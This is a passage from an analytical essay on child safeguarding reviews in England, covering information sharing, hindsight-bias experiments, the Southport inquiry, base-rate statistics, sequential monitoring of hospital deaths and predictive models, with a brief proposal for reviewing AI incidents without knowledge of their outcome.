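The word "escalation" may be part of the difficulty, because many staff hear it as an attack on a colleague. An earlier overview reported that some staff felt more able to "share a professional difference". Changing the name takes almost no effort, but these reports of how staff felt don't show that they went on to settle more disagreements.

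### Why people do not pass information on

Sidebotham and colleagues blame poor information sharing on a culture that puts privacy first, in which professionals kept personal information to themselves unless they actively decided to share it. One family doctor, for instance, did not tell the antenatal service that a pregnant woman had wanted an abortion but was too late to have one. The child died at 19 months from an unexplained head injury that was not accidental. The researchers do not think more guidance would help, because professionals already know that sharing matters, and the law and national guidance already allow it where a child's safety is at stake. They suggest reversing the default, so that professionals share anything relevant to a child's welfare unless they have a reason not to, which they would write down.

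The overview of all 21 years, by Dickens and colleagues, offers more ordinary reasons. A professional may hold back because they:

- are very busy, and know that the other person is too
- tried before, and the response put them off
- don't know whom to tell
- aren't sure that what they know is significant
- fear damaging their relationship with the family over a mere suspicion
- fear blame for breaching someone's privacy
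- find the computer system hard to use, or it isn't working
- know that no service is available to help anyway.

Privacy is one of the eight reasons listed here, so it is doubtful that changing the default would be enough, although the overviews do not measure how much each reason contributes. The change would help a doctor who worries about confidentiality, but it would do little for a teacher who has made three referrals and never heard back, and it would send more material to an office that is already too busy to answer. Sidebotham and colleagues also ask child protection agencies to give prompt feedback to people who make referrals, which addresses a different reason on the list and could be easier to achieve.

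### The record since 2019

The new system of rapid and local reviews has produced familiar findings. In the fourth annual report of the national Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, 53% of reviews concerned a child who had already experienced neglect, according to Local Government Lawyer's *More than half of reviews of serious child safeguarding cases concerned children*. The panel's report covered the year to March 2023, when the panel received 393 notifications, 146 of them about deaths. The panel announced that 46% of the following year's notifications concerned deaths and 36% concerned babies under one.

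The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Annual Report 2023 to 2024* praises the skill and imagination of many practitioners and sees some grounds for optimism, but cites timely information sharing as an example of an "engrained" challenge. Powell's *Persistent themes in safeguarding reviews* reports that in October 2026 the panel was still drawing together the themes that recur across reviews.

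Percentages from different periods are hard to compare because reviewers' interests change. Reviewers noted poverty in 35% of cases from 2014 to 2017 and in 49% from 2017 to 2019. Dickens and colleagues can't say whether more families were poor or more reviewers mentioned poverty. The same doubt applies to any count of failings. The phrase "professional curiosity" first appeared in the overview of the 2005 to 2007 cases, and reviewers who knew the phrase may have been more likely to notice when curiosity was lacking.

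### Did reviewing change practice?

Critics have doubted for decades that inquiries change everyday practice. In 1986 the sociologist Robert Dingwall wrote that they were making no lasting impact. In 2009 Lord Laming, who had led the inquiry into the death of eight-year-old Victoria Climbié, was so frustrated by the lack of progress that he wrote "NOW JUST DO IT" in capitals in a report to the government. At events Dickens and colleagues held in 2022, one comment on the repeated messages was that it "feels like Groundhog day".

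The reviews themselves have clearly changed. Reports from 2009 to 2011 contained 47 recommendations on average. The average fell to 7 in the next two overviews and was 10 in a sample of 33 reports from 2017 to 2019. Reports also became shorter, from often more than 100 pages to an average of 33 pages. A local board can act on ten recommendations more easily than on 47. But some of the fall may only be a change of label, since many newer reports contain "learning points" or questions for the board. The number of recommendations reflects how reviewers write and doesn't measure whether anyone follows their advice.

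The number of deaths doesn't show whether reviews work either. Until 2017, there were about 28 reviews a year of deaths directly caused by maltreatment, and that number changed very little. Over roughly the same period, child protection enquiries by councils rose from 72,100 in 2004 to 201,200 in 2019. Central government funding for councils fell by 49% in real terms between 2010-11 and 2017-18. The steady number of deaths might mean that reviews achieved nothing, or that better practice made up for growing need and shrinking budgets. There is no comparable country without reviews that could help show which explanation is right.

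Dickens and colleagues say the benefit is unproven, and they think some messages did damage by contributing to "an illusion of simplicity and predictability". When report after report mentions domestic violence, drug use, mental illness and a poor assessment, readers start to feel that the danger was obvious and that staff only had to do their jobs. But many families have all these problems without a child dying or being seriously harmed. Brandon and colleagues had similarly concluded that most of their 161 cases were essentially unpredictable, and that even someone who knew the whole picture could not always have foreseen the outcome. In most of the reviews, though, professionals had not known about some of the hardships in the child's life, and knowing about them would have helped staff understand the child's situation.

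The illusion has practical consequences. When a failure looks simple, the natural response is to add another instruction. In 2013 the government cut its guidance from 390 pages to 97, but the new version linked to 45 other documents totalling about 3,500 pages. Staff at the 2022 events complained of "information overload". If the same problem keeps coming back, managers may also conclude that staff refuse to learn, when the work may be hard in the same way each time. For example, a social worker must win a father's trust while doubting what he says, and no review can remove that conflict.

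The replies to the critics come mostly from people who carry out the recommendations. Almost a hundred of them attended the two events, where some traced changes to particular reviews. In one area, a review led to free training for hotel staff, taxi drivers and people in the licensed trade on how to recognise and report sexual exploitation. After a review about young parents, another area introduced a specialist health visitor for pregnant teenagers and work with young fathers. Others said that reviews had little impact, or that they had led to more child protection referrals, which could be good or bad.

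These accounts are probably true, but the people who gave them had a stake in the work, and no school-based staff attended. It is also hard to credit a change to one review when new laws, reorganisations and other reports are taking effect at the same time. Munro's finding about the 1970s may be the best evidence that inquiries can work, but it concerns something that a new procedure could fix. Harder changes, such as getting a busy person to read an old file and think again, are also harder to check. Some areas have interviewed practitioners and members of the public a year after a review to see whether it had the intended effect.

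## Experiments on hindsight, and what they do to an inquiry's verdict

Everyone who writes a report on a child's death knows from the start how the case ended. When they call a warning sign obvious or an assessment poor, they may be right, but they may also be showing hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable a known outcome was. Since the 1970s psychologists have measured this bias by giving the same case to people who know the ending and people who don't.

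### Fischhoff's experiments

The best-known experiments appear in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave several hundred students in Israel short accounts of real events they were unlikely to know about. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group of students estimated the probability of each ending without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence saying which ending had happened. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of the four were told a false one.

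Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who thought the British had won put it at 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students rated an ending as more probable if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was proportionally largest for the endings that had seemed least likely, so it may be especially strong in reviews of something as rare as a child's death.

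The ending also changed which facts looked important. According to one sentence in the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this sentence 5.8, and students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, to someone reading a social work file after a death, a line that nobody noticed before may seem the most important one on the page.

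Fischhoff then asked 80 other students who knew the ending to answer as if they didn't. This instruction hardly helped, and their estimates were still 9.2 points above those of students who didn't know the ending. In a third experiment, students had to guess how others who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. This third task is close to what an inquiry does when it decides what a social worker ought to have seen.

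People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened.

Reconsidering a judgment after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Fischhoff accepts that someone who hears of another Gurkha victory may have learned something about such wars, and that nobody can say what the true probability of a single war's outcome was. People go wrong when they believe they would have known the outcome beforehand.

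FORRT's catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three later attempts to repeat the study, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) and found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Pinto (2024) reports the other failure in almost the same words as the Brazilian study, so the two may share their data. Hundreds of other experiments have looked for the bias with different tasks, and reviews of that work generally find it. But its size varies widely, and there is no standard correction that a reader could apply to an inquiry's verdict.

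### Negligence and suspected abuse

Courts have the same difficulty as inquiries, because they already know that harm has happened when they judge whether a defendant took reasonable care. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this with a scenario in which a city had to decide whether to pay for bridge tenders over the winter in case of a flood. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the people who judged the question in advance wanted the city to hire them, while 56.9% of those who acted as jurors after a flood thought it should have.

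Training in law does not seem to remove the bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 fairly junior German judges, with one to eight years of experience, and told only some of them the outcome. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, a summary of their 2016 article, the judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and were therefore more likely to find negligence. The two groups did not differ significantly on the vaguer question of whether some kind of harm was foreseeable, but the researchers suspect that the groups understood that question differently.

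*I Knew It All Along* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016) used a case closer to child protection. In the study, 526 students at an American university read a story about John, a teacher who coaches a boy called Robbie at baseball. In one version, John does many things that abusers do when they groom a child: he has Robbie sit on his lap, goes with players to the bathroom and always offers Robbie a lift home. A second version adds that a court later convicted John of molesting 20 children. In a third, John behaves unremarkably. The students rated how likely it was that John was a child molester, from 0 to 100. Those who knew of the conviction had to give the rating they would have given without knowing of it.

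| Version of the story | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No grooming | 17 |
| Grooming, outcome unknown | 31 |
| Grooming, outcome known | 61 |

The grooming signs raised the average by 14 points, and the news of the conviction raised it by another 30. The students therefore did notice something, which contradicts the view that grooming is invisible until afterwards. But they were far less sure than the people who knew the ending thought they would have been without knowing it. An average of 31 is also weak evidence of whether anyone would have acted. The task was also easier than the real one, because the story put all the signs on a page and a half, whereas in life a parent, a teacher and a neighbour might each have seen one of them.

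### Professionals who review case notes

Medicine has the best evidence on hindsight bias in professionals, because doctors regularly review the care of patients who have died. Banham-Hall and Stevens invited 93 clinicians to score the care in three invented cases, and chose at random whether each patient recovered or died soon after going home. St Emlyn's' *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* reports that clinicians scored identical care for a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. In a headache case, the score was adequate if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died, but a chest pain case showed no such difference. Senior doctors were as prone to the bias as junior ones.

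A Dutch experiment, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found a smaller effect that could still decide whether someone passes. Sixty-two supervisors of trainee family doctors marked diagnostic decisions out of ten in 2023, with five or below meaning insufficient. The average mark was 6.26 when the case ended well and 5.25 when it ended badly.

Professionals in another study showed less hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues asked 52 psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who work with offenders to rate a murderer's risk of reoffending on release. Students who learned that he had later committed a violent offence put the risk at 78 out of 100 on average, against 57 for students who did not know. The professionals' averages were 50 and 45, a difference that was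 not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that these professionals have learned to resist the bias because colleagues, lawyers and judges scrutinise their assessments. That may be right, but the two groups of professionals compared here had only 14 and 22 members, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The study most like an inquiry is also the smallest. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors a case based on a real investigation into a homicide by a psychiatric patient. Halfway through the discussion, the doctors learned that the case had ended in homicide, in suicide or without incident. In the preliminary results, from ten participants, the ending changed how the doctors read the case but not which treatment plan they preferred. After hearing of a homicide, they picked out passages about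 risk to others that they had paid less attention to before.

None of these experiments tested people who review child deaths. Such reviewers are experienced, take months and hear from many witnesses, whereas most of the participants read a short text and gave a number. According to Palo Alto University's summary, hindsight bias comes from careful causal reasoning, in which people look for facts that account for what happened and give little weight to the others. An inquiry spends a year or more reasoning this way, so the extra time may not protect reviewers from the bias.

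### First and second stories

Investigators can always ask what caused the cause, so at some point they have to stop. *Improving practice* (Munro, 2005) argues that they usually stop at a familiar kind of failure that seems to explain the event, and that in child protection this is nearly always a professional's mistake. Similarly, investigations of plane crashes and anaesthetic accidents used to blame human error in at least 70% of cases, while three-quarters of child abuse inquiries criticised professionals. Both fields responded in similar ways, by blaming the individual, giving more detailed instructions and monitoring work more closely. Munro thinks investigators should treat a mistake as the starting point of their investigation.

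In *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, Munro (2018) uses safety researchers' distinction between a "first story" of what went wrong and a "second story" of why each act made sense to the person at the time. In the case of Victoria Climbié, the first story is that a social worker did not read a doctor's report to the end and missed comments about suspected abuse. The second story includes the office fax machine, which had needed servicing for some time and had smudged the pages. Disciplining the social worker without fixing the machine would leave the next report just as hard to read.

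Lord Laming ended his inquiry into Victoria's death "amazed" that nobody had followed fairly simple procedures. Munro thinks his amazement should have prompted further questions. In *Focus on what went wrong isn’t making child protection safer*, Mills, a retired social worker, similarly criticises Laming's remark that the social workers only had to do "the simple things properly". Mills calls this close to a tautology, since it explains their failure by saying that they failed. He would rather study ordinary practice, because disasters are a tiny and unusual part of the work.

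The second story has its own weakness. Almost any act made sense to the person who did it, so an investigator who asks only why it made sense may excuse bad work. Munro partly deals with this by separating two kinds of error. In the first, people know how to do a task correctly but do it wrongly. In the second, they make a reasonable decision and the less likely outcome follows, as when a social worker leaves a child at home because that seems best on balance, and the child comes to harm. Munro wants employers to agree in advance on how they will judge decisions, using principles the police developed for their own officers, so that staff know they will be judged on what they knew at the time.

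A second story does not remove hindsight either. Its author still knows the ending, and chooses which acts need explaining because of it.

### The systems method of case review

*Learning together to safeguard children* (Fish, Munro and Bairstow, 2008) turned this critique into a method for reviewing cases, adapted from accident investigation in aviation, engineering and health. Reviewers select documents, then interview staff individually about how the case looked to them. From this they write a narrative that keeps each agency's view separate, since a teacher and a police officer may have understood the same week differently. They pick out the episodes that mattered most and list what helped or hindered good work in each. Finally, they look for patterns that probably affect other cases. For instance, an assessment form may steer every social worker who uses it towards some questions and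 away from others.

Reviewers can use the method on routine cases, including ones that went well. Fish and colleagues tried it in two pilot reviews with local safeguarding boards in England, changed it in response to staff feedback, and presented the result as a preliminary version. The pilots show that reviewers can work this way, but two reviews can't show whether the method makes children safer or finds more than an ordinary review of the same cases would.

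The conversations are the most useful part of the method and also the part most open to hindsight. Staff recall what they thought before a death, and Fischhoff's research on the Nixon visits suggests that their memories will have shifted. If a social worker says in an interview that she was always uneasy about a father, a note she wrote at the time is much better evidence of her unease than her later recollection.

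### The reply from the inquiries

Some failures were plain without hindsight. Anyone who checked the work on Victoria Climbié's case while she was alive would have found much of it poor. Munro, who had read every British inquiry report since 1973, wrote in 2005 that practice in the case was "outstandingly worse than any other". Four social services departments and two specialist police teams had known the child, and doctors had twice admitted her to hospital because they suspected abuse.

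Knowing the outcome does not always lead to blame. In Munro's count of 45 reports, a quarter criticised nobody. After Liam Johnson died in London in 1989, his MP demanded a public inquiry, saying that "something went very wrong". The inquiry concluded that nobody could have predicted the death and that no professional deserved blame.

These are good answers, but they cover only some of what inquiries conclude. A reviewer can establish from the record whether a worker opened a file, visited a child or followed a procedure, and the answer does not depend on how the case ended. Hindsight has more influence when the reviewer has to judge how good the work was or how clearly the signs pointed to danger. The clinicians in Banham-Hall and Stevens's study agreed on the facts, since they had all read the same ones, but disagreed about whether the care was good enough.

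### Testing the Southport verdict

The Lead's *Victims at the heart of a damning inquiry* reports that Sir Adrian Fulford, presenting his report on the Southport murders, said he was "putting out of mind the so called benefits of hindsight". He also said the attack "could have been, and it should have been, prevented". Fischhoff's students, too, tried to ignore the outcome, but most of the hindsight effect remained. Fulford's assurance can't settle whether hindsight influenced his verdict, but it is possible to check individual decisions against what was on record, who held it and what the rules required at the time.

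| Decision | On record at the time, and with whom | What the rules or the job required | Does the criticism depend on the ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presfield High School left AR's safeguarding file unopened | The full file, on the school's own system | Knowing the history of a new pupil with a safeguarding record | No |
| Police took AR home from the bus in March 2022 | The knife and his stated wish to stab someone, with the constables; his history, in other records | Dealing with a possible crime; whether to arrest was a matter of judgement | Only slightly |
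| Prevent closed three referrals | Knives and some violent web searches, with Prevent; more searches, with the school | Assessing whether AR might be drawn into terrorism, and if so sending him to a panel | Partly, since the signs of terrorism were open to dispute |
| No agency took charge of the risk to others | A meeting in January 2020 discussed who should assess it and named no lead | No rule clearly gave anyone the job | No, as to the gap; yes, as to how much it mattered |

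The criticism of the agencies mostly holds up after allowing for hindsight, because the best evidence for it is what people wrote or said before the murders. Whoever made the "holding the baby" remark in January 2020 saw the gap in responsibility four years before they happened. But where the rules gave nobody the job, "should have been prevented" is a criticism of whoever designed the arrangements more than of the staff who worked within them.

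Other parts of the verdict are less secure. The report says that AR's path to grave violence "was signposted repeatedly and unambiguously", as quoted in Newswav's *Southport killer’s parents ‘bear considerable blame’ for ‘preventable’ attack, damning report finds*. Anyone can check "repeatedly" by counting the incidents, but the experiments give reason to doubt judgements like "unambiguously". Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". The agencies' ratings of AR's risk fell over the years, but the people who made them lacked much of the history. Nobody had the whole record before the murders, so no rating shows what a well-informed person would have thought at the time.

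The verdict is strongest if it means that the agencies could have foreseen serious violence of some kind. They could not have foreseen an attack on a children's dance class, and Fulford did not need to show that they could have.

### Can reviewers set the ending aside?

The simplest remedy is to tell people to ignore what they know, and the evidence on it is mixed. Such an instruction barely helped Fischhoff's students. Kamin and Rachlinski gave some of their jurors an instruction about hindsight, and 56.9% of them still found that the city should have hired the tenders, the same share as among jurors who did not get the instruction. But an instruction did work for Weber and colleagues, who told some students that the later offence could not have been known at the time and that they should disregard it. Those students rated the risk at 64, not significantly above the 57 given by students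 who had never heard of the offence. Weber and colleagues think the instruction worked because it concerned the exact task and came just before the rating. They also warn that the benefit of such instructions can fade unless someone repeats them.

It may help to ask reviewers to estimate an outcome's probability twice, first knowing what happened and then as if before the event. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave average estimates of 59% and then 49%. Another technique is to make reviewers work out how the same facts could have led to a different outcome. Palo Alto University's summary describes this as one of the most effective measures, but adds that nobody had tested it on judges deciding criminal negligence.

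It is more reliable to withhold the outcome from reviewers. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest this for expert witnesses in malpractice cases, who could receive only the information the doctor had at the time. They concede that this would not work for a famous case. Almost every British reviewer will have heard of Southport, for example.

### Reviewing an AI incident

An AI company could do this more easily than a safeguarding board, because most AI incidents are not famous and logs are timestamped. It would start by reconstructing the record as it stood at each decision. Suppose an employee closed an alert about a user who later caused harm. The review file for that decision would hold the log up to that minute, the model version, the escalation rule then in force, and the other alerts in the queue. It would leave out anything added afterwards, including the incident's title and severity rating.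 Someone who knows the outcome should not choose the extracts, because the lines that hint at it will stand out to them. It is safer to use a fixed rule, such as including everything the employee's screen could show in the hour before the decision.

Some reviewers would then judge the decision without learning what followed. The experiments described here that compared people who knew the outcome with people who did not are in a sense tests of this step, and most found that withholding the outcome changes the judgement. They did not test whether an organisation learns more from its own incidents by reviewing them this way.

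The company should also mix in cases that ended well, chosen from similar alerts in the same period. If the reviewers would have escalated the harmless cases nearly as often as the harmful one, the employee did not miss a clear sign. Winters and Jeglic's story without grooming similarly showed how much suspicion John aroused when he did nothing unusual. Mixing alone is not enough. The Dutch supervisors each marked three cases that ended well and three that ended badly, but the bias remained because they could see the endings. Harmless cases are also worth reviewing because, as Banham-Hall and Stevens point out, reviewers may overlook real mistakes when a patient survives.

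Each file needs several reviewers. *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement* (Te, 2021) reports moderate to high disagreement between clinicians who judge the care in the same notes. The company should keep every reviewer's opinion, since a decision that divides the reviewers was probably a hard one.

A second team, which does know the outcome, still has to find out how the harm happened and write the second story. Perhaps the employee had 300 alerts to clear that day, or the screen did not show earlier alerts about the same user. If this team reruns the model and gets the harmful output in 2 of 1,000 attempts, it can estimate how likely that output was, which nobody could do for the outcome of the Gurkha war. But the team still would not know whether the employee should have expected it.

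All of this is only a proposal for AI, because the experiments were about wars, court cases and patients. A company could test it at little expense by giving two groups of its own reviewers the same incident files, with the endings removed for one group. It could also use a language model as a blind reviewer, as long as the model's training data does not include news reports of the incident.

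## The statistics of rare events: when joining weak signs helps

Blind reviewers can judge whether the signs in a file looked alarming. But finding out whether such signs usually mean danger requires counting the families who show them and come to no harm, and reviews of deaths don't include those families.

Children's social care received more than 650,000 referrals in 2018-19, according to Dickens and colleagues. Maltreatment directly caused about 28 of the reviewed deaths each year, or roughly one for every 23,000 referrals. This is only a rough guide to the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is before anyone considers a warning sign. The two figures come from different years, some children had several referrals, and some of the children who died may have had none.

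With a base rate this low, a sign can turn up in most reviews and still predict very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers find domestic violence in 60% of fatal cases. If 60% of all referred families also have it, it doesn't help a social worker judge which child is in danger. If only 30% of the other families have it, it is twice as common in fatal cases, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. Finding it then raises the estimated risk of death from one in 23,000 to about one in 12,000. Reviews give the rate among fatal cases but not among other families. Even a sign present in every fatal case and in only 1% of other families would pick out about 230 of those families for each death.

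Social workers also try to prevent injuries and neglect, which are far more common than deaths. A sign that is useless for predicting a death may still help them prevent these harms.

### Screening 10,000 children

In 1988 Browne and Saqi estimated the results of using known risk factors to screen 10,000 children from the general population. Munro cites their estimate that the screening would find 33 high-risk cases, miss 7 and wrongly flag 1,195 families. If each family counts as one case, the screening would correctly leave the other 8,765 unflagged.

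| | High risk | Not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 1,195 | 1,228 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 8,765 | 8,772 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is 33 out of 1,228, or about 2.7%. Yet the test is fairly good. It finds 83% of the high-risk cases and wrongly flags only 12% of the others, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 7. Most of the alarms are wrong because only one child in 250 is at high risk.

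The same test's alarms would be right much more often in a group where one child in ten was at high risk. Among 10,000 children in that group, it would find 825 of the 1,000 at high risk and wrongly flag about 1,080 others, so 43% of its alarms would be right. Munro notes that abuse is much more common among families known to child protection services, but that high accuracy is still hard to achieve there. One reason may be that many of these families share the same risk factors, which is partly how they came to the services' attention. The instruments of the time also could not predict how severe the abuse would be, which social workers need to know before they remove a child.

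Whether 2.7% is too low depends on what happens after the alarm. A health visitor could reasonably make an extra call on 1,228 families to reach 33 children at high risk, but nobody could justify taking them all to court.

### Five signs, or one sign five times

Inquiries often say that somebody should have put the small worries together. The arithmetic supports them, on one condition. It is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Each new sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. If the odds that a child is in serious danger start at 1 to 1,000, and each sign is three times as common when the danger is real, the numbers grow like this:

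| Independent signs | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 to 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 to 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27 to 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 81 to 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 243 to 1,000 | 20% |

Five people who each know of only one of these signs would put the risk at 0.3% and reasonably do nothing. Someone who knew of all five would put it at about 20%, which is too low to justify removing a child but is a good reason to visit the home today.

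This works only if the signs are independent, meaning that among children in danger, and among children who are not, one sign doesn't make another more or less likely. If a neighbour sees a bruise and tells the school, the school tells the doctor, and the doctor and the police both tell social care, the file may hold five entries about one bruise, but the probability is still 0.3%. Similarly, several agencies had records of AR's threat to kill a pupil in October 2019, but these concerned a single event, while his attack that December was a new one. Stephen Meurs's case fits the table better, because the doctor, the health visitor and the neighbour had each noticed something different.

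Most real signs partly overlap. A depressed parent is more likely to miss appointments whether or not the child is in danger, so the missed appointments add less once a reader knows about the depression. If the first sign has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each of the other four has a ratio of only 1.5 once the earlier signs are known, all five bring the probability to about 1.5%. A file therefore needs to show who observed what, and when, so that its reader can tell how much each entry adds.

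Waiting for all five signs also misses most of the children in danger. Suppose each sign appears in 60% of dangerous homes and 20% of the others, which gives the ratio of 3. In a population with 1,000 dangerous homes and a million others, a rule that requires all five signs would flag 320 of the other homes and only 78 of the dangerous ones, missing 922.

Reassuring signs count too. If thriving babies are three times as common in safe homes as in dangerous ones, a health visitor's note that a baby is thriving cancels one of the worrying signs. A reviewer who counts only the worrying signs will make almost any family look dangerous.

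The same reasoning applies to AI incidents. A hundred users who repost one screenshot of a chatbot's threat have supplied one observation. Two monitors built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, so the second one's flag may add little to the first's. Unlike a child-death reviewer, an AI developer can use its logs to count how often a sign appears when nothing goes wrong. But it still needs enough confirmed incidents to estimate how often the sign appears when something goes wrong, and if incidents are rare, that half of the ratio will be uncertain.

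### Deciding when the evidence is enough

Signs usually arrive one at a time, and someone has to decide after each one whether to act. Every check is another chance of a false alarm. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, point out that an ordinary significance test at the 5% level will eventually give a false alarm if it is repeated after every case indefinitely. For the 371 heart transplants they studied, repeating the test throughout the series raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 17%.

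The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this by fixing the error rates in advance. The user chooses α, the acceptable chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong, and β, the acceptable chance of missing a real danger. After each observation, the user adds the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total, which has the same effect as multiplying the odds by that ratio. The user acts if the total rises above ln((1−β)/α), accepts that nothing is wrong if it falls below ln(β/(1−α)), and otherwise keeps watching.

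With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the upper line is ln(90), or 4.50, and the lower line is −2.29. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.10 to the total, but a retelling of the same sign adds nothing. Four such signs bring the total to 4.39, just below the upper line, and a fifth brings it to 5.49. The health visitor's good news would subtract 1.10, so it would then take six worrying signs to cross the line.

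The formula does not include the base rate, so an α of 0.01 does not mean that 99% of alarms are right. A total exactly on the line means that the evidence favours danger by 90 to 1. If the starting odds of danger are 1 to 1,000, the probability of danger is then only about 8%. At those odds, the evidence would have to favour danger by 1,000 to 1 for an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, which would put the line at 6.91 and require seven signs to cross it.

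False alarms added up in a national system that watched for unusual numbers of deaths in English hospitals. It covered 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at 135 hospital trusts, which made more than 16,000 combinations, each with only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* calculates that chance alone may have produced up to 49 of the 255 alerts over three years, or 19%. A company that applied such a rule separately to millions of users would need a far stricter threshold, or its reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms.

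### Heart surgery at Bristol

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the method to records of heart operations on babies under one at the Bristol Royal Infirmary from 1984 to 1995. The hospital's children's heart surgery later led to an inquiry by the General Medical Council. With boundaries the researchers considered reasonable, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register came out, while the surgery was still going on.

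This result rests on several assumptions. The risk-adjusted test compared the deaths with the number expected given how ill the patients were, so that a unit is not penalised for taking harder cases. It therefore needed a believable figure for expected deaths, and the timing suggests that at Bristol this depended on the register. The hospital would also have had to record its deaths accurately and have somebody run the test as the results came in. The date also depends on where the statisticians put the boundaries.

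The choice of comparison can matter a great deal. The same study tested the records of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of his patients. The test would have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the comparator. It found no significant departure from the expected results for a team of heart surgeons in London, which is some reassurance that it does not flag everyone.

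Poloniecki and colleagues found similar variation when they ran seven tests on one series of heart transplants. St George's Hospital in London had suspended its transplant programme in 2000 because of concern that more patients were dying than before. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. The researchers set the sequential test to decide between their benchmark death rate of 15% and a rate of 20%. Because these rates are close, each outcome provided little evidence. A death added 0.29 to the total and a survival subtracted 0.06. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.20, the threshold for an alarm was 2.77, and the total crossed it at the 56th operation. A simple test of average mortality first raised an alarm at the 16th operation, while a test for five deaths in a row did not do so until the 230th. At the end of the series, three tests indicated too many deaths and four did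 not.

They also point out that nobody can calculate a test's false-alarm rate if people choose and run the test because the results already look bad. This applies to Bristol, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues picked knowing about the scandal. Their analysis therefore shows that the records contained a detectable signal, but not how many blameless units the same monitoring would have flagged.

For that, researchers have to apply one rule to every hospital. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* did this for 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, looking for hospitals where the odds of death were at least double the expected odds. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alerts, at three hospitals. The state's public reports identified five, at two hospitals. This was also a study of old data, but the close match suggests the method does not raise too many alarms.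 British children's heart units now monitor risk-adjusted deaths in near real time, and *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery* reports that clinical teams have found this helpful.

Heart surgery suits the test because a unit carries out hundreds of similar operations and knows within 30 days which patients have died. A single family does not produce a series like this, and nobody has measured the likelihood ratios of most of what teachers and health visitors record. An AI model that does the same kind of task thousands of times a day is more like the surgical unit, although its developer must decide whether to carry the count over to a new version.

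### Predictive models in children's services

A predictive model combines many signs at once and can allow for the overlap between them, if it has enough past cases to learn from. In 2020 Vicky Clayton, Michael Sanders and colleagues tested such models for What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre. They used three to seven years of records from four English councils to test whether the models could predict eight outcomes. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) explains that each prediction was made at a point where a social worker had to decide whether and how far to intervene. One outcome was whether a case closed with no further action would return within 12 months and become serious enough for statutory intervention.

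Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that the models on average missed four out of five children at risk, and that six out of ten of their flags were wrong. No model reached a positive predictive value of 65%, a standard the researchers considered too low for real use. Adding the text of social workers' reports made some models better and others worse. Sanders thought the text was an unreliable guide because staff and working methods change. The London borough of Hackney had already dropped a commercial system in 2019 because it had not brought the expected benefits.

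These models' flags were right four times in ten, far better than the 2.7% in Browne and Saqi's estimate, but the models were predicting more common events among families already known to social workers. They also found only a fifth of the cases, whereas Browne and Saqi's screening would find four-fifths. Lowering the threshold for a flag finds more children but wrongly accuses more families, and a model can avoid this trade-off only if it has better information.

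The English study measured accuracy on past records, not whether social workers make better decisions when they can see a score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tested this in a randomised trial with 4,681 referrals in one American county. Teams of about five workers had minutes to decide whether to investigate each family. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years. The score used only past child welfare records, which the workers could already look up.

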